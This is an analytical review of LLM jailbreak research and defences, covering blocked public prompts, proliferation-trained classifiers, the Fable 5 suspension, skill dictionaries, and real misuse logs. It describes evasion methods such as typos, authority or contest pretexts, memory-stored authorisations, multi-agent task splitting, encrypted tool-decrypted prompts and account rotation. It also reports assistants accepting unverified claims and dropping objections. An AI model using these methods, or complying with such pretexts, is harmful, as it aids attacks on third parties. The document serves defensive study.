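Shen and colleagues also observed the effect of a developer starting to block prompts that were already public. They combined 55 prompts from the 11 largest groups with 390 questions that OpenAI's rules barred its models from answering. They tested these on three versions of GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time.

| GPT-3.5 version (2023) | Success without a jailbreak | Average success with a jailbreak | Success of the best jailbreak |
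|---|---|---|---|
| March | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| June | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| November | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |
| November, typos in 5% of words | not applicable | 38.8% | 77.8% |
| November, typos in 10% of words | not applicable | 27.9% | 85.7% |

The old jailbreak prompts stopped working between June and November. The November model refused to answer even a harmless sum when these prompts were attached to it. The researchers concluded that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard against the prompts themselves. The results for forbidden questions also support this conclusion. The model still answered about 42% of them without a jailbreak (many were about topics such as legal advice or political campaigning), but adding an old jailbreak made an answer much less likely.

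This worked well against copied prompts but much less well against edited ones. Random typos in 5% of the words restored about half of the average success that the prompts had lost since March, and rewording by a language model did nearly as well. Adding more typos made the best prompt more successful but lowered the average, perhaps because it also made many prompts harder for the model to follow. For most methods, an attacker needed fewer than ten rewordings on average to beat the original prompt's result. OpenAI's safeguard evidently responded to more than exact text, since a few typos didn't defeat it entirely, but it still depended heavily on wording.

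The researchers also tested 129 prompts from the smaller groups. The prompts' average success rate fell from 64.4% in March to 16.2% in November, but three still worked more than 80% of the time. Two came from Discord and one from a prompt-sharing website. An attacker with a long list of old prompts could have tried them all and found one that still worked.

### Training on variants of each attack

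If changing a few words is enough to get past a block, the developer can make those changes first. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers watch for new jailbreaks and quickly block the whole class each one belongs to, instead of expecting to build a safeguard that resists every jailbreak. Their method relies on what they call proliferation, in which a language model summarises the strategy of one observed jailbreak and writes new jailbreaks that use the same strategy to ask for other kinds of harm.

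The researchers tested this on six techniques. In one, an attacker's model keeps rewording a request until it works. The other five are hiding the request inside another task, encoding it, leading up to it over several messages, filling the input with examples of a model complying, and asking the model to add a warning instead of refusing. For each technique, the defender saw between one and 25 successful examples and generated 1,000 variants. The researchers then tried five defences, including text patterns written by a model, a simple classifier on embeddings, and Llama Guard 2, an existing input classifier that they retrained on the variants and an equal number of harmless prompts.

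The retrained classifier did best. Given one observed example of each technique, it reduced the attack success rate by 99.6% on new attacks of the same kind. It reduced the rate by 93.6% on altered versions of each technique that, for example, used a different code or hid the request in a different sort of task. Text patterns also did well on new attacks of the same kind, reducing the success rate more than 15-fold, but they lost much more of their effect than the classifier did when the technique changed slightly.

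The researchers also trained the same classifier on the observed attacks alone, repeated until the training set was as large as the one with variants. The average success rate across familiar and altered attacks was about 12% against this classifier, compared with about 1.3% against the one trained with 1,000 variants per technique. Both classifiers started from the same observed attacks and trained on the same number of examples, so the improvement came from variety. Training on many wordings of each strategy is a step from storing known bad inputs towards recognising techniques.

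The experiment is less informative about determined attackers, because Peng and colleagues prepared the altered attacks in advance and nobody tried to find a way around the retrained classifier. All the altered attacks also used one of the six techniques that the defender had already seen. Proliferation sometimes went wrong too. In one example, the model was supposed to write a jailbreak about making a bomb but wrote a request for a device to warn the neighbours in an emergency. If too many such requests end up in the training data labelled as attacks, the classifier learns to block harmless questions.

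Retraining barely raised the refusal rate on a collection of real ChatGPT queries, but this was an easy test for false positives. Its compilers had filtered out inappropriate content, so the collection probably contained few legitimate requests that resemble attacks. The researchers also point out that Llama Guard 2 had probably never trained on this collection, and that some of the good result may come from retraining adapting the model to it.

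A rapid response also comes too late for the first victims. Peng and colleagues assume the developer can identify successful jailbreaks afterwards, for instance with a review too slow to run while the model answers. They think the approach suits misuse in which each failure does limited harm or the attacker needs the jailbroken model for a long time, but is inadequate on its own when one answer could do great damage.

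Developers now use parts of this process on commercial models. OpenAI's regression tests are one example. Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible jailbreaks of Fable 5. It is also setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. The company has proposed a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, and it promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms that a jailbreak is among the most severe. It acknowledges that a jailbreak may exploit a fundamental capability and take a long time to patch.

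### The Fable 5 suspension

The best-documented recent case of patching a known jailbreak began shortly after Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Researchers at Amazon had tested the model's cybersecurity safeguards, and Anthropic showed their report to Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security. She describes it in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave the model open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code with vulnerabilities they had planted. Fable 5 refused to do a security review of the code but fixed it when asked. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs.

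A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it. Kahn (2026) explains in *‘Fix this code’* that an attacker could therefore use the same method to find weaknesses in other people's software. In one case, according to Anthropic, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) describes what happened next. On the evening of Thursday, June 11, Amazon called US officials about its findings, and at least five other companies called as well. On Friday morning, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called again at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. The letter imposing export controls arrived shortly before 5:30 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.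 The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Because the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, it cut off access for everyone.

Anthropic and the government disagreed about how much there was to fix. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had dismissed the finding as isolated, and that there would have been no order if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Anthropic considered the jailbreak narrow, and in its tests even its small Haiku 4.5 model could reproduce the one exploit. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the controls. Moussouris argued that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed", because the requests were ordinary defensive ones and blocking them would make the model worse at repairing software. She believed she was the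 only outside expert who had read the report, so the public account of the technique comes mostly from her and Anthropic.

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the reported behaviour. The government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic agreed in exchange to tell the government about malicious activity, search for and address security risks, and contribute to standards for later models. The episode, including negotiations, lasted less than three weeks, which is quick for a new classifier but a long time for a model to be unavailable.

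### What does the 99% measure?

Anthropic does not say how many attempts its blocking rate of over 99% for Amazon's technique is based on, or how much those attempts differed. The number of attempts limits the precision of the rate. If the true blocking rate were exactly 99%, a tester would have about a 5% chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent attempts (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). So a tester needs roughly 300 independent attempts without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is above 99%.

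The variety of the attempts matters even more. A case could be one of Amazon's original requests about one of Amazon's files, or a reworded request about code the classifier has never seen. Shen and colleagues' results show that the figures for these two kinds of case can be far apart. Rapid Response suggests that training on many variants narrows the gap, but Anthropic does not say whether it generated any.

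The figure doesn't cover related techniques, which could work much as Amazon's did, by presenting a forbidden task as a different and more innocent one. Many programming tasks require a model to notice weaknesses in code, and a classifier that has learned to stop one of them may not stop the others. Anthropic writes that it aimed the classifier at the *behaviour* in the report, which sounds broader than the technique, but it gives a blocking rate only for the technique. Researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That is reassuring in general, but it doesn't show how often the classifier blocks related techniques.

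An attacker may still learn something from a blocked request. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, one of the models that found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests. The patch may therefore have had more effect on which model answers than on what a user could learn. The requests that aren't blocked may also be less serious than they sound, since Anthropic expects any information that gets through to lack the detail an attacker would need.

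### Who paid for the patch?

Even a filter that matched the exact wording of this attack would have flagged honest programmers, who routinely ask models to fix their code. Precision, which is supposed to be the main strength of blocking known attacks, was therefore hard to achieve here even in principle. Anthropic acknowledged extra false positives without giving a number, but these are weak evidence of how much the classifier had learned, because they could come from a broad classifier that recognises many related requests or a narrow one that reacts to a common phrase.

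In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris complained that the patch had slowed defenders, as she had predicted. Fable 5 now passed some coding and debugging, the daily work of people who defend software, to a weaker model. She argued that attackers could use foreign models or ones with downloadable weights instead. Anthropic's list of benign uses, which its classifiers are not meant to block, includes debugging and repairing simple or already identified vulnerabilities. The company attributes such blocks to the larger safety margin it deliberately set for Fable 5.

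Customers noticed the blocks as well. The founder of a company that routes requests between AI models told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). On September 1, two months after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic released Fable 5.1. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the new model is allowed to look for software vulnerabilities, though it still passes to an Opus model any request to write exploits, test systems by attacking them or search compiled programs for flaws. Users no longer need to present a search for vulnerabilities in source code as a repair job. Partly because of this change, programmers can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session than under Fable 5's previous cybersecurity safeguards.

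## Are new jailbreaks mostly recombinations of old techniques?

The case for technique-level defence is strongest if attackers mostly recombine a limited set of methods. Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adversarial Déjà Vu* that new jailbreaks largely reuse "adversarial skills" from earlier attacks. A skill is one reusable element of an attack, such as pretending that a request is for academic research. To test this hypothesis, the researchers tried to rebuild recent attacks from skills found in older ones.

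### From attack papers to a dictionary

The researchers started with 32 papers on jailbreaks, published between November 2022 and November 2024. For each example attack, an automated pipeline compared the original harmful request with its jailbreak version and listed the skills used to rewrite it. Language models wrote a readable description of each skill. The same skill often turned up in attacks that otherwise had little in common. For instance, a persuasion-based attack and one that searches for strategies automatically both create an academic pretext.

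The pipeline extracted 16,901 skills, many of them near-duplicates, so the researchers compressed them into a dictionary of about 397 primitives, each with a name, a definition and an example. They built the dictionary only from attacks that appeared before August 15, 2024, and kept later attacks for testing. *Adversarial Déjà Vu* reports a 35-fold compression, although 16,901 divided by 397 is about 43. The reported figure is probably based only on skills from before the cutoff, which would number roughly 14,000.

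### How sparse coding rebuilds a new skill

The compression uses sparse dictionary learning, a general method for describing many items as mixtures of a few building blocks. Each item has to be a list of numbers, such as an embedding. In its standard form, the method looks for the dictionary D and the weights a₁, …, aₙ that minimise

Σᵢ ( ‖xᵢ − D aᵢ‖² + λ ‖aᵢ‖₁ ).

Here xᵢ is the list of numbers for skill i, and the columns of D are the primitives. The weights aᵢ are how much of each primitive goes into the mixture, so D aᵢ is the rebuilt skill. ‖xᵢ − D aᵢ‖² is the squared distance between the real skill and the rebuilt one. ‖aᵢ‖₁ adds up the sizes of the weights, and λ is the penalty per unit of weight. A higher λ pushes more weights to exactly zero, which makes the mixture sparser but the match less accurate. The primitives also need a fixed maximum length, because otherwise longer primitives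 with smaller weights would give the same mixture at a lower penalty.

To test a new skill, researchers freeze D and look only for the best weights. Suppose the shoe shop's engineers have three primitives: false authority, storytelling and encoding. To keep the arithmetic simple, each skill is a list of four numbers, and each primitive has a 1 in its own place and zeros elsewhere:

- false authority = (1, 0, 0, 0)
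- storytelling = (0, 1, 0, 0)
- encoding = (0, 0, 1, 0)

A customer asks for a bedtime story in which an area manager reads out the discount code, and the customer spells one word of the request backwards. The engineers represent this request as (0.8, 0.6, 0.05, 0). Weights of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.05 would match it exactly, but if λ is 0.2, the penalty would be 0.2 × 1.45 = 0.29. With weights of 0.7, 0.5 and 0, the squared error is 0.1² + 0.1² + 0.05² = 0.0225 and the penalty is 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.24, for a lower total of 0.2625. The method therefore gives the backwards spelling a weight of 0 and represents the request as a mixture of false authority and storytelling.

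Another customer pastes in dozens of invented conversations in which the bot hands over codes, in a few cases to supposed staff. This message might be represented as (0.3, 0, 0, 0.9), where the last number stands for something that no primitive covers. The dictionary's best fit is a weight of 0.2 on false authority. The squared error is then 0.1² + 0.9² = 0.82, compared with 0.90 for using no primitives, so the dictionary explains almost nothing. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, none of which stands neatly for one idea, but a large error would likewise suggest a new skill.

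Dabas and colleagues found few such failures. Each skill from attacks after the cutoff needed only about five to seven primitives on average, and the rebuilt versions scored highly for how well they explained the originals. As the researchers added more of the older attacks to the dictionary, this score rose and then levelled off at about 4.3 to 4.4, presumably out of 5. They interpret the levelling off as a sign that novelty is diminishing.

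The score could also have levelled off because more attacks of the same sort don't help explain the rest. An average can hide a few skills that the dictionary explains badly, and a defender most needs to know about those. The test period also ran only from mid-August to November 2024, and the academics who published attacks in those months had presumably read many of the earlier papers.

### Training on combinations

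If attackers recombine old skills, a developer can try the combinations first. *Adversarial Déjà Vu* describes a training method, Adversarial Skill Compositional Training (ASCoT), that selects several skills, rewrites a harmful request to use them together, and trains the model to resist the result. One example combines a request for runnable code with an opening story that invokes authority. Rapid Response, by contrast, generated many variants of one observed strategy at a time.

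The researchers trained two small open models, LLaMA-3.1-8B and Zephyr-7B, and compared ASCoT with other defences on harmful answers, general capability and over-refusal (refusing harmless requests). ASCoT reduced harmful answers to attacks that were absent from its training, including attacks spread over several messages, without a sharp rise in over-refusal. Against two commercial reasoning models from 2025, it was competitive with Claude Sonnet 4 and did better than OpenAI's o4-mini on most types of attack, with similar over-refusal rates.

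The researchers attribute the improvement to covering more skills, and found that adding more training data alone was not enough. Variety also mattered more than quantity in Rapid Response.

ASCoT tests the hypothesis more strictly than the dictionary does, because a model can only refuse an attack if it recognises something about it. But the test attacks are older than ASCoT, so their inventors could not have designed them to get around it. The results also come from models with seven or eight billion parameters, and a commercial developer would want to see them repeated on a much larger model.

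### Do other studies find the same reuse?

No independent group appears to have published a replication of the dictionary, but researchers using other methods have also found reuse. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) set an attacker model against a defender model in *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*. The attacker started with strategies from ten jailbreak papers and revised its approach based on its failed attacks. The researchers then trained the defender to refuse the attacks that had worked, and started another round.

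Fiction and role-play made up about 25% of the successful strategies in the first round, but less than 5% after the defender's training. The most common kinds were then technical, neutral-sounding language (about 24%) and indirect or hypothetical questions (about 22%). Closely related kinds had already made up about 20% and 15% of successes in the first round, so the attacker seems to have moved mostly to methods it already had. Its success rate fell from 73% to 7% by the end of training.

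One strategy in the second round looked more inventive because it closely resembled an advanced multi-message attack that was not in the ten papers. This surprised the researchers, but the attacker was a version of DeepSeek-R1, a general language model whose training data may have described the attack. Two rounds are also too few to show whether an attacker under pressure eventually runs out of old methods and invents new ones.

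*RedDarwin* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also found that strong attacks often combine reusable mechanisms in new ways. Experienced human attackers seem to rely on familiar methods as well. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) used 28 jailbreaks, most of them from professional testers and submissions to Anthropic's bug bounty. Nineteen disguised text with ciphers, and the other nine used techniques such as role-play and prompt injection. Some combined several strategies. The researchers picked these jailbreaks for their experiment, so the numbers don't show how often attackers in general use ciphers.

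### Does a similar description mean a similar mechanism?

Dabas and colleagues rely on language models to describe skills, and these descriptions can be misleading. A language model might write "claims a legitimate role" both for the customer who says she works in the shop and for one who says he is researching discount codes for a university. A safeguard trained to block the first customer may still let the second through. Two attacks with quite different descriptions can also affect a model in the same way.

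Some members of the same group have since argued, in *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (Kang, Dabas and colleagues, 2026), that categories written by people need not match the way a model organises its own behaviour. They ran 1,494 jailbreak prompts from 32 papers through a small Mistral model and recorded its internal activations. When they plotted the activations in two dimensions, prompts from different types of attack often lay close together.

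This suggests there are even fewer distinct mechanisms than the papers' labels imply, but a two-dimensional plot is weak evidence. The researchers needed 25 dimensions to keep 73% of the variation in the data, and groups that are far apart in 25 dimensions can overlap in two.

They also tested whether the activations helped them choose training examples. They trained the model on between 50 and 100 prompts that were spread out in the 25 dimensions, and compared it with a model trained on randomly chosen prompts. With 100 prompts, the model explicitly refused 498 of about 2,000 attacks in one test, compared with 461 after random selection. The spread-out selection did better at every size, but never by more than about two percentage points. Since they compared it with random selection, the experiment does not show whether activations are a better guide than written descriptions.

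Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, found more variety in models' internal activations. They collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts made with 35 attack methods and trained probes to predict from a model's activations whether an attempt would succeed. When the training and test attempts used the same methods, the probes were right on more than 80% of test attempts for three of the five open models and at least 70% for the other two.

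The researchers then took the ten most successful methods, trained probes on nine and tested them on the tenth. Average accuracy was typically below 70%, and individual probes often did worse than guessing. The exception was a Mistral model with little safety training, where the probes carried over better. The researchers concluded that different jailbreaks work through different mechanisms inside a model.

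The probes may also have failed because they learned quirks of the nine training methods and missed something that all ten had in common. ASCoT trains on hundreds of primitives, and its results suggest that broader coverage helps. For a defender who has only a few examples, though, either explanation supports the warning in *DoubtProbe* that detectors lag behind new prompt patterns.

### Can a dictionary describe anything?

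The number of jailbreak techniques depends largely on how finely someone divides them, since they don't come in natural units. *Paper2Skill* (2026) sorts 30 jailbreak studies into five categories, FAR.AI's testers use 67 primitives, and Dabas and colleagues have about 397. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), a study of real conversations with chatbots, grouped tactics into 5,688 clusters.

The last study shows where such a number comes from. GPT-4 read 16,854 harmful prompts and identified 105,438 uses of tactics, about six per prompt. The researchers then merged tactics when the embeddings of their definitions had a similarity above 0.75. They compared definitions rather than names because GPT-4 sometimes gave the same tactic very different names. A lower threshold would have merged more tactics and left a smaller number.

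The prompts came from two collections of conversations, one with 2,526 clusters and the other with 3,903. Merging the collections produced 5,688 clusters. If the clusters stayed roughly the same in the merge, only 741 of them, or about 13%, appeared in both collections. With so little overlap, it is unlikely that attackers share a small set of tactics, unless the clusters are so narrow that many are variants of the same technique. Either way, a defender who used clusters this narrow would keep encountering new ones.

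If the categories are very broad, by contrast, nothing ever looks new. Almost any future jailbreak could go under "context manipulation", one of the five categories in *Paper2Skill*, but the label would hardly help anyone block it.

A dictionary of 397 primitives is between these extremes, but it is more flexible than its size suggests. There are about 5.2 trillion ways to choose six primitives from it, even before anyone adjusts the weights, so a close match to a new skill is less surprising. One new skill typically needed five to seven primitives. If attackers simply reused an old skill, one primitive should often be enough. A mixture of six may mean that the new skill combines six old ideas, or just that its description falls between six old descriptions.

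A control experiment could help separate these explanations. Researchers could use the same dictionary to rebuild skills unrelated to jailbreaks, such as ways to open a cover letter or explain a sum to a child. If it rebuilt those about as well as it rebuilds new attacks, a high score would mostly reflect the dictionary's flexibility. If it did much worse, there would be a stronger case that new attacks reuse old techniques.

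### Does a defence that knows the parts recognise the whole?

Even if every new jailbreak only recombines old techniques, a safeguard that stops each technique alone might still let the combination through. In *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) combined individually weak techniques and raised the attack success rate on an open OpenAI model from 14.3% with a single technique to 71.4%. They used only 70 prompts on one model, so the exact figures may not hold for other prompts or models.

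ASCoT's results agree with this. *Adversarial Déjà Vu* reports that models need to train on combinations of several skills, not just single skills, to withstand complicated attacks. This supports ASCoT as a method, but it limits how much the hypothesis can help defenders. A developer who knows all the skills has a good source of training examples, but still has to train on enough combinations of them.

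Combining techniques can also weaken an attack. *Structural Jailbreaks Generalize but Do Not Compound* (2026) found that exploiting a second known weakness, by switching to a language other than English, consistently lowered the success of an attack that worked well alone. A developer therefore doesn't have to treat every combination as a serious threat. But nobody can tell which combinations will work just from knowing the techniques in them, so someone has to test them.

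### Two candidates for a new technique

Many-shot jailbreaking fills a prompt with hundreds of examples of a model behaving badly, which makes the model reading the prompt more likely to do the same. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024) calls the attack "newly feasible" because developers had recently enlarged context windows, the amount of text a model can read at once. The attack becomes predictably more effective as the number of examples grows into the hundreds.

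A dictionary from the end of 2023 would probably have contained the basic idea of many-shot jailbreaking. The 32 attacks studied by Kang and colleagues include one from October 2023 that used a few examples of this kind. Sparse coding would have described many-shot jailbreaking as the same skill, which is a fair description. But a developer whose model still refused after five examples would have had no reason to expect it to comply after three hundred. The dictionary records which skill an attacker uses but not how much, and here the attack's success depended on the number of examples.

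The second candidate is much more recent. In August 2026, SecurityWeek's *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* reported an attack that the security company Adversa AI calls Cryptographic Context Injection. The attacker encrypts the harmful instructions so that a filter checking the prompt can't read them. The model then decrypts them with its own code-execution tool, and tends to treat the result as more trustworthy than the same words from a user. The attack still worked on xAI's Grok when the researchers published their report. It had become less successful against Google's Gemini by August, and the researchers don't know why.

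Jailbreaks already used encryption before the 2026 attack. Kang and colleagues include a cipher attack from August 2023 and a custom encryption attack from February 2024, both well before the cutoff for the Déjà Vu dictionary. The dictionary also has a primitive for requesting runnable code, so it could probably have described the 2026 attack as a mixture of encryption and code requests. But that description would have missed what made the attack work. In the older attacks, the model itself had to read the disguised text. In the 2026 attack, the readable instructions first appear in a tool's output, which a filter on the user's messages doesn't cover. A developer who had trained the filter on every known cipher would still have had to start checking the tool's output.

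Both attacks relied on abilities that models had only recently gained, one on long context windows and the other on tools for running code. An old dictionary is therefore probably least reliable just after developers give models a new ability. Research on such abilities also tends to be thin at first. In *Paper2Skill*, tool misuse and memory tampering are each represented by only one study out of 30.

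### A test for a new technique

These two cases suggest that a technique should count as new to a defence if training on all the older techniques does not prepare the defence for it. This definition is more useful than one based on the technique's description. The experiment by Kirch and colleagues, which left out one method at a time, is a model for measuring this kind of novelty.

A developer would train two copies of the same defence on equally large sets of examples. One set would contain only older techniques and their combinations, and the other would also include the new technique. The developer would then attack both copies with fresh variants of the new technique and calculate

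novelty gap = success rate without training on the technique − success rate with training on it.

Suppose the attack succeeds 8% of the time against the copy trained without the technique and 5% of the time against the copy trained on it. The gap is three percentage points, so training on older techniques was nearly enough to stop the attack. If the rates are 60% and 5%, the gap is 55 points and the technique is new to this defence, even if a dictionary can describe it perfectly. Rates of 60% and 57% would also give a gap of three points, but because training on the technique hardly helps. The encrypted-context attack could produce this result against a filter that doesn't receive the decrypted text. The gap is therefore meaningful only if the attack rarely succeeds against the copy trained on the technique.

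ASCoT's results provide the first half of this comparison for attacks from late 2024, since its models trained on older skills and then faced newer attacks. Nobody appears to have published the full test, or to have tried the August 2024 dictionary on attacks from 2026. Trying the dictionary on those attacks would be a much harder test than the original, because it would cover two years of new attacks and new abilities for attackers to exploit.

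## Which techniques do real misusers rely on, and what do they do when blocked?

Most jailbreaks in research papers come from people who set out to find one. Criminals and government agents have other goals, such as stealing passwords or influencing an election, and need a jailbreak only when a model refuses to help. Often the model has no obvious reason to refuse. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) reported that attackers most commonly use language models for research and troubleshooting, as everyone else does.

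Early work on misuse covered much more than jailbreaks. In *Generative AI Misuse*, Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024) classified the tactics used in about 200 incidents that became public between January 2023 and March 2024, involving images, audio and video as well as text. Someone who fakes a politician's voice with a tool that will clone any voice is misusing AI but has no safeguard to get past. Researchers need to see users' conversations with AI systems to find out what people do when there is a safeguard.

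### Prompt logs that hackers left exposed

In August 2026, Cisco Talos, the threat research group of the networking company Cisco, published a study of hackers' conversations with AI coding assistants. Assistants such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor log users' prompts on their machines. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*, the hackers had exposed these logs online through their own security mistakes. They had used the assistants to write malware, run scams and look for software vulnerabilities.

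Talos found that most of the time, the user simply claimed to have permission and the model complied. It found no sophisticated encoding or elaborate tricks. One of the most common claims was that the user owned the server or website, and in many cases the model accepted this without proof. Other users described their work as a bug bounty or a capture-the-flag contest, in which players break into systems built for the purpose. One Chinese-speaking operator kept calling his work a contest while his assistant looked for ways to watch live surveillance cameras without an account. The assistant carried out more than 4,200 actions for him over two sessions.

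Some users split the work across sessions and files so that no single request looked dangerous. The operators of Hephaestus, a toolkit that breaks into organisations without human supervision, divided each campaign among more than a dozen specialised AI agents. They wrote 15 numbered playbooks, one for each stage, and gave no agent the whole objective. They also worded their instructions neutrally, avoiding verbs that suggest an attack. The operators broke into a series of targets, mainly in Southeast Asia, and Talos found little or no evidence that any model objected.

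A Russian-speaking fraudster used a standing authorisation. He wrote in the model's memory that he was a penetration tester (someone companies hire to attack their own systems) and that all his targets were approved in advance. Because the memory carries over between sessions, he had to make the claim only once.

Professional testers seem to work differently, judging by the many ciphers among the jailbreaks in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. Testers try to beat strong safeguards, whereas the people in the logs usually faced a model that accepted a plain assertion. A defence trained only on testers' attacks might therefore stop ciphers but still fail when a user simply claims to own the server.

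Talos does not say how many logs it collected or how often each technique worked, so "common" is its analysts' impression, not a measured rate. Some of its ten case studies also contain little evidence about safeguards. In one, the researchers recovered the hacker's configuration files but no conversation. In another, the conversations don't show whether AI helped build the criminal tool.

### Do developers see the same methods?

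Developers, who can watch misuse on their own services, describe similar pretexts. Google Threat Intelligence Group's May report describes a group of hackers who told Gemini to act as a senior security auditor and claimed to be auditing a router. Google classes this as a simple form of attack. It also wrote that, in early 2026, attackers had made no breakthrough in getting past the core security logic of the most advanced models.

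Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Many relied on standing instructions, as the Russian-speaking fraudster did. People running influence operations, which try to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind them, wrote their doctrine into files and reused it almost word for word across hundreds of sessions. One man in Bangladesh wrote a program to request fake news from Claude in fixed batches of 15 headlines, three detailed stories and 15 image descriptions.

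Such repetition helps the defender. A developer can recognise a reused file by exact or close matching, without understanding why the instructions work. A fixed batch size can also help identify an operation, much like the browser name with an extra space in Bianco's example. Anthropic built detections around the behaviour of several of these operations to spot them if they returned. But because each detection is specific to one operation, a new group using the same technique might not trigger it.

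Splitting tasks may become more common even among people who aren't trying to evade safeguards. The November edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers increasingly moving beyond basic prompting to autonomous multi-agent frameworks. These frameworks divide a job into small tasks for efficiency, which also leaves each agent with a request that looks harmless.

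### Changing the story

Several reports describe what people did after a model refused or objected. The simplest response was to add a claim. In one of the Talos cases, a man was sending real emails to tens of millions of old addresses to find out which still worked. When he asked the model whether this was legal, it called the plan "phishing-adjacent", because the recipients had not signed up and the subject lines implied that they had accounts with him. He disputed the law, and the model conceded part of his argument but kept its main objection. He then claimed that his site had once had about 50 million users. The model accepted this without evidence and dropped the objection.

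Other misusers changed their pretext after a refusal. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), a hacker with links to China asked Gemini to find vulnerabilities on a system he had already broken into, and Gemini declined to give details. When he posed as a contest player, Gemini gave him information he could use to exploit the system. Joyce (2025), in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, adds that he kept using the contest pretext for several weeks, for phishing and other work. An Iranian state group that met refusals while developing malware posed as a student with a final project, or as someone writing an article on cybersecurity. Google does not say how often this worked. The group's worst setback came from pasting in a script that contained its server's address and encryption key, rather than from a refusal. The script helped Google disrupt the wider campaign.

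Rewording a request was sometimes enough to get past Claude's objections. Anthropic banned an account that had used Claude to build an election-manipulation platform aimed at Malaysia. When Claude refused a request, the user negotiated milder wording and kept building towards the same capability. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator had Claude score a radio station's staff partly on their political loyalty. Claude flagged the political criterion, so he gave it a neutral name and kept the scoring. He also wanted Claude to name real people as militants, to provoke action by the security forces. When Claude refused, he switched to a story based on anonymous sources. Anthropic does not say whether the new version still named anyone.

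Repeating a cover story did not always overcome a model's objections. A man with little programming knowledge got a model to write software for flooding websites with traffic by saying he wanted to test his home network. He appeared to control nearly 2,000 hijacked Android televisions. The model began to object as he asked for changes and the number of connected devices grew. He repeated that the devices were his own virtual machines, and the model kept objecting, but by then he had a basic version of the tool.

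### Changing the model or the account

A blocked user can also switch to another model. A Spanish-speaking hacker in the Talos study wanted an AI agent to find weaknesses in small applications that run inside the messaging service Telegram. The first model refused, and he spent a lot of time trying to persuade it. He then switched to an uncensored model, one without such safeguards, which did the work quickly. In at least one case, his agent then copied an application's database with the records of more than 1,300 users.

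Recognizing his pretexts better would not have helped the first model's developer stop him, because the second model had no safeguards to get past. The refusal delayed him only for the time he spent arguing. It would have hindered him more if the job had required abilities that only a few companies' models have. Refusals are therefore likely to matter most for tasks that weaker, freely available models can't do.

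Misusers also use extra accounts to keep going. The man in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to get around usage limits and avoid detection. Google Threat Intelligence Group found one group trying to use a public script that registers premium accounts and immediately cancels them. The script reportedly handles the puzzles and text-message codes meant to keep bots out. Another group used relay software that pools accounts with several AI companies, so a ban removes only one account and each company sees only part of the group's activity.

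Some attackers used other people's accounts. According to Anthropic, a French-speaking activist ran a month-long hacking campaign entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model. His software switched between keys so that his requests blended in with the owners' requests. SecurityBrief describes an intruder who broke into a company's cloud account and switched on AI services there. A safeguard that is more lenient with customers who have a long, honest record would be just as lenient with a thief using their accounts.

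OpenAI told Anthropic about someone who had returned to its platform after earlier misuse. Anthropic then investigated and found an operation that used Claude to write batches of political posts in Kenya. The case suggests that one developer's enforcement may reach only part of an operation, and that developers can find more of it by sharing what they know.

### How much effort did it take?

None of these reports measures the time or money that people spent on getting past a refusal. The accounts still allow a rough comparison.

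| Response | Case | Result | Apparent effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a claim | Bulk emailer calls the recipients his former users (Talos) | Model drops its objection | Two replies |
| Repeat the claim | Man with hijacked televisions calls them his own machines (Talos) | Model keeps objecting, but he already has a basic tool | A long argument |
| Change the pretext | Hacker poses as a contest player (Google) | Gemini gives useful information | One reframed request, then weeks of reuse |
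| Try several pretexts | Iranian group poses as a student or writer (Google) | Success rate unknown | Probably a sentence or two each time |
| Use milder wording | Builder of the Malaysian platform (Anthropic) | Work continues | Some negotiation |
| Move to another model | Hacker targeting Telegram applications (Talos) | New model complies | Much time on the first model, then a switch |
| Rotate accounts | Fake-news producer in Bangladesh (Anthropic) | Operation continues until Anthropic bans it | Unknown, but scripts can automate registration |

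The last row describes a way to avoid limits and detection, and Anthropic does not link it to any particular refusal. The table omits task splitting because Talos presents it mainly as a way to prevent refusals.

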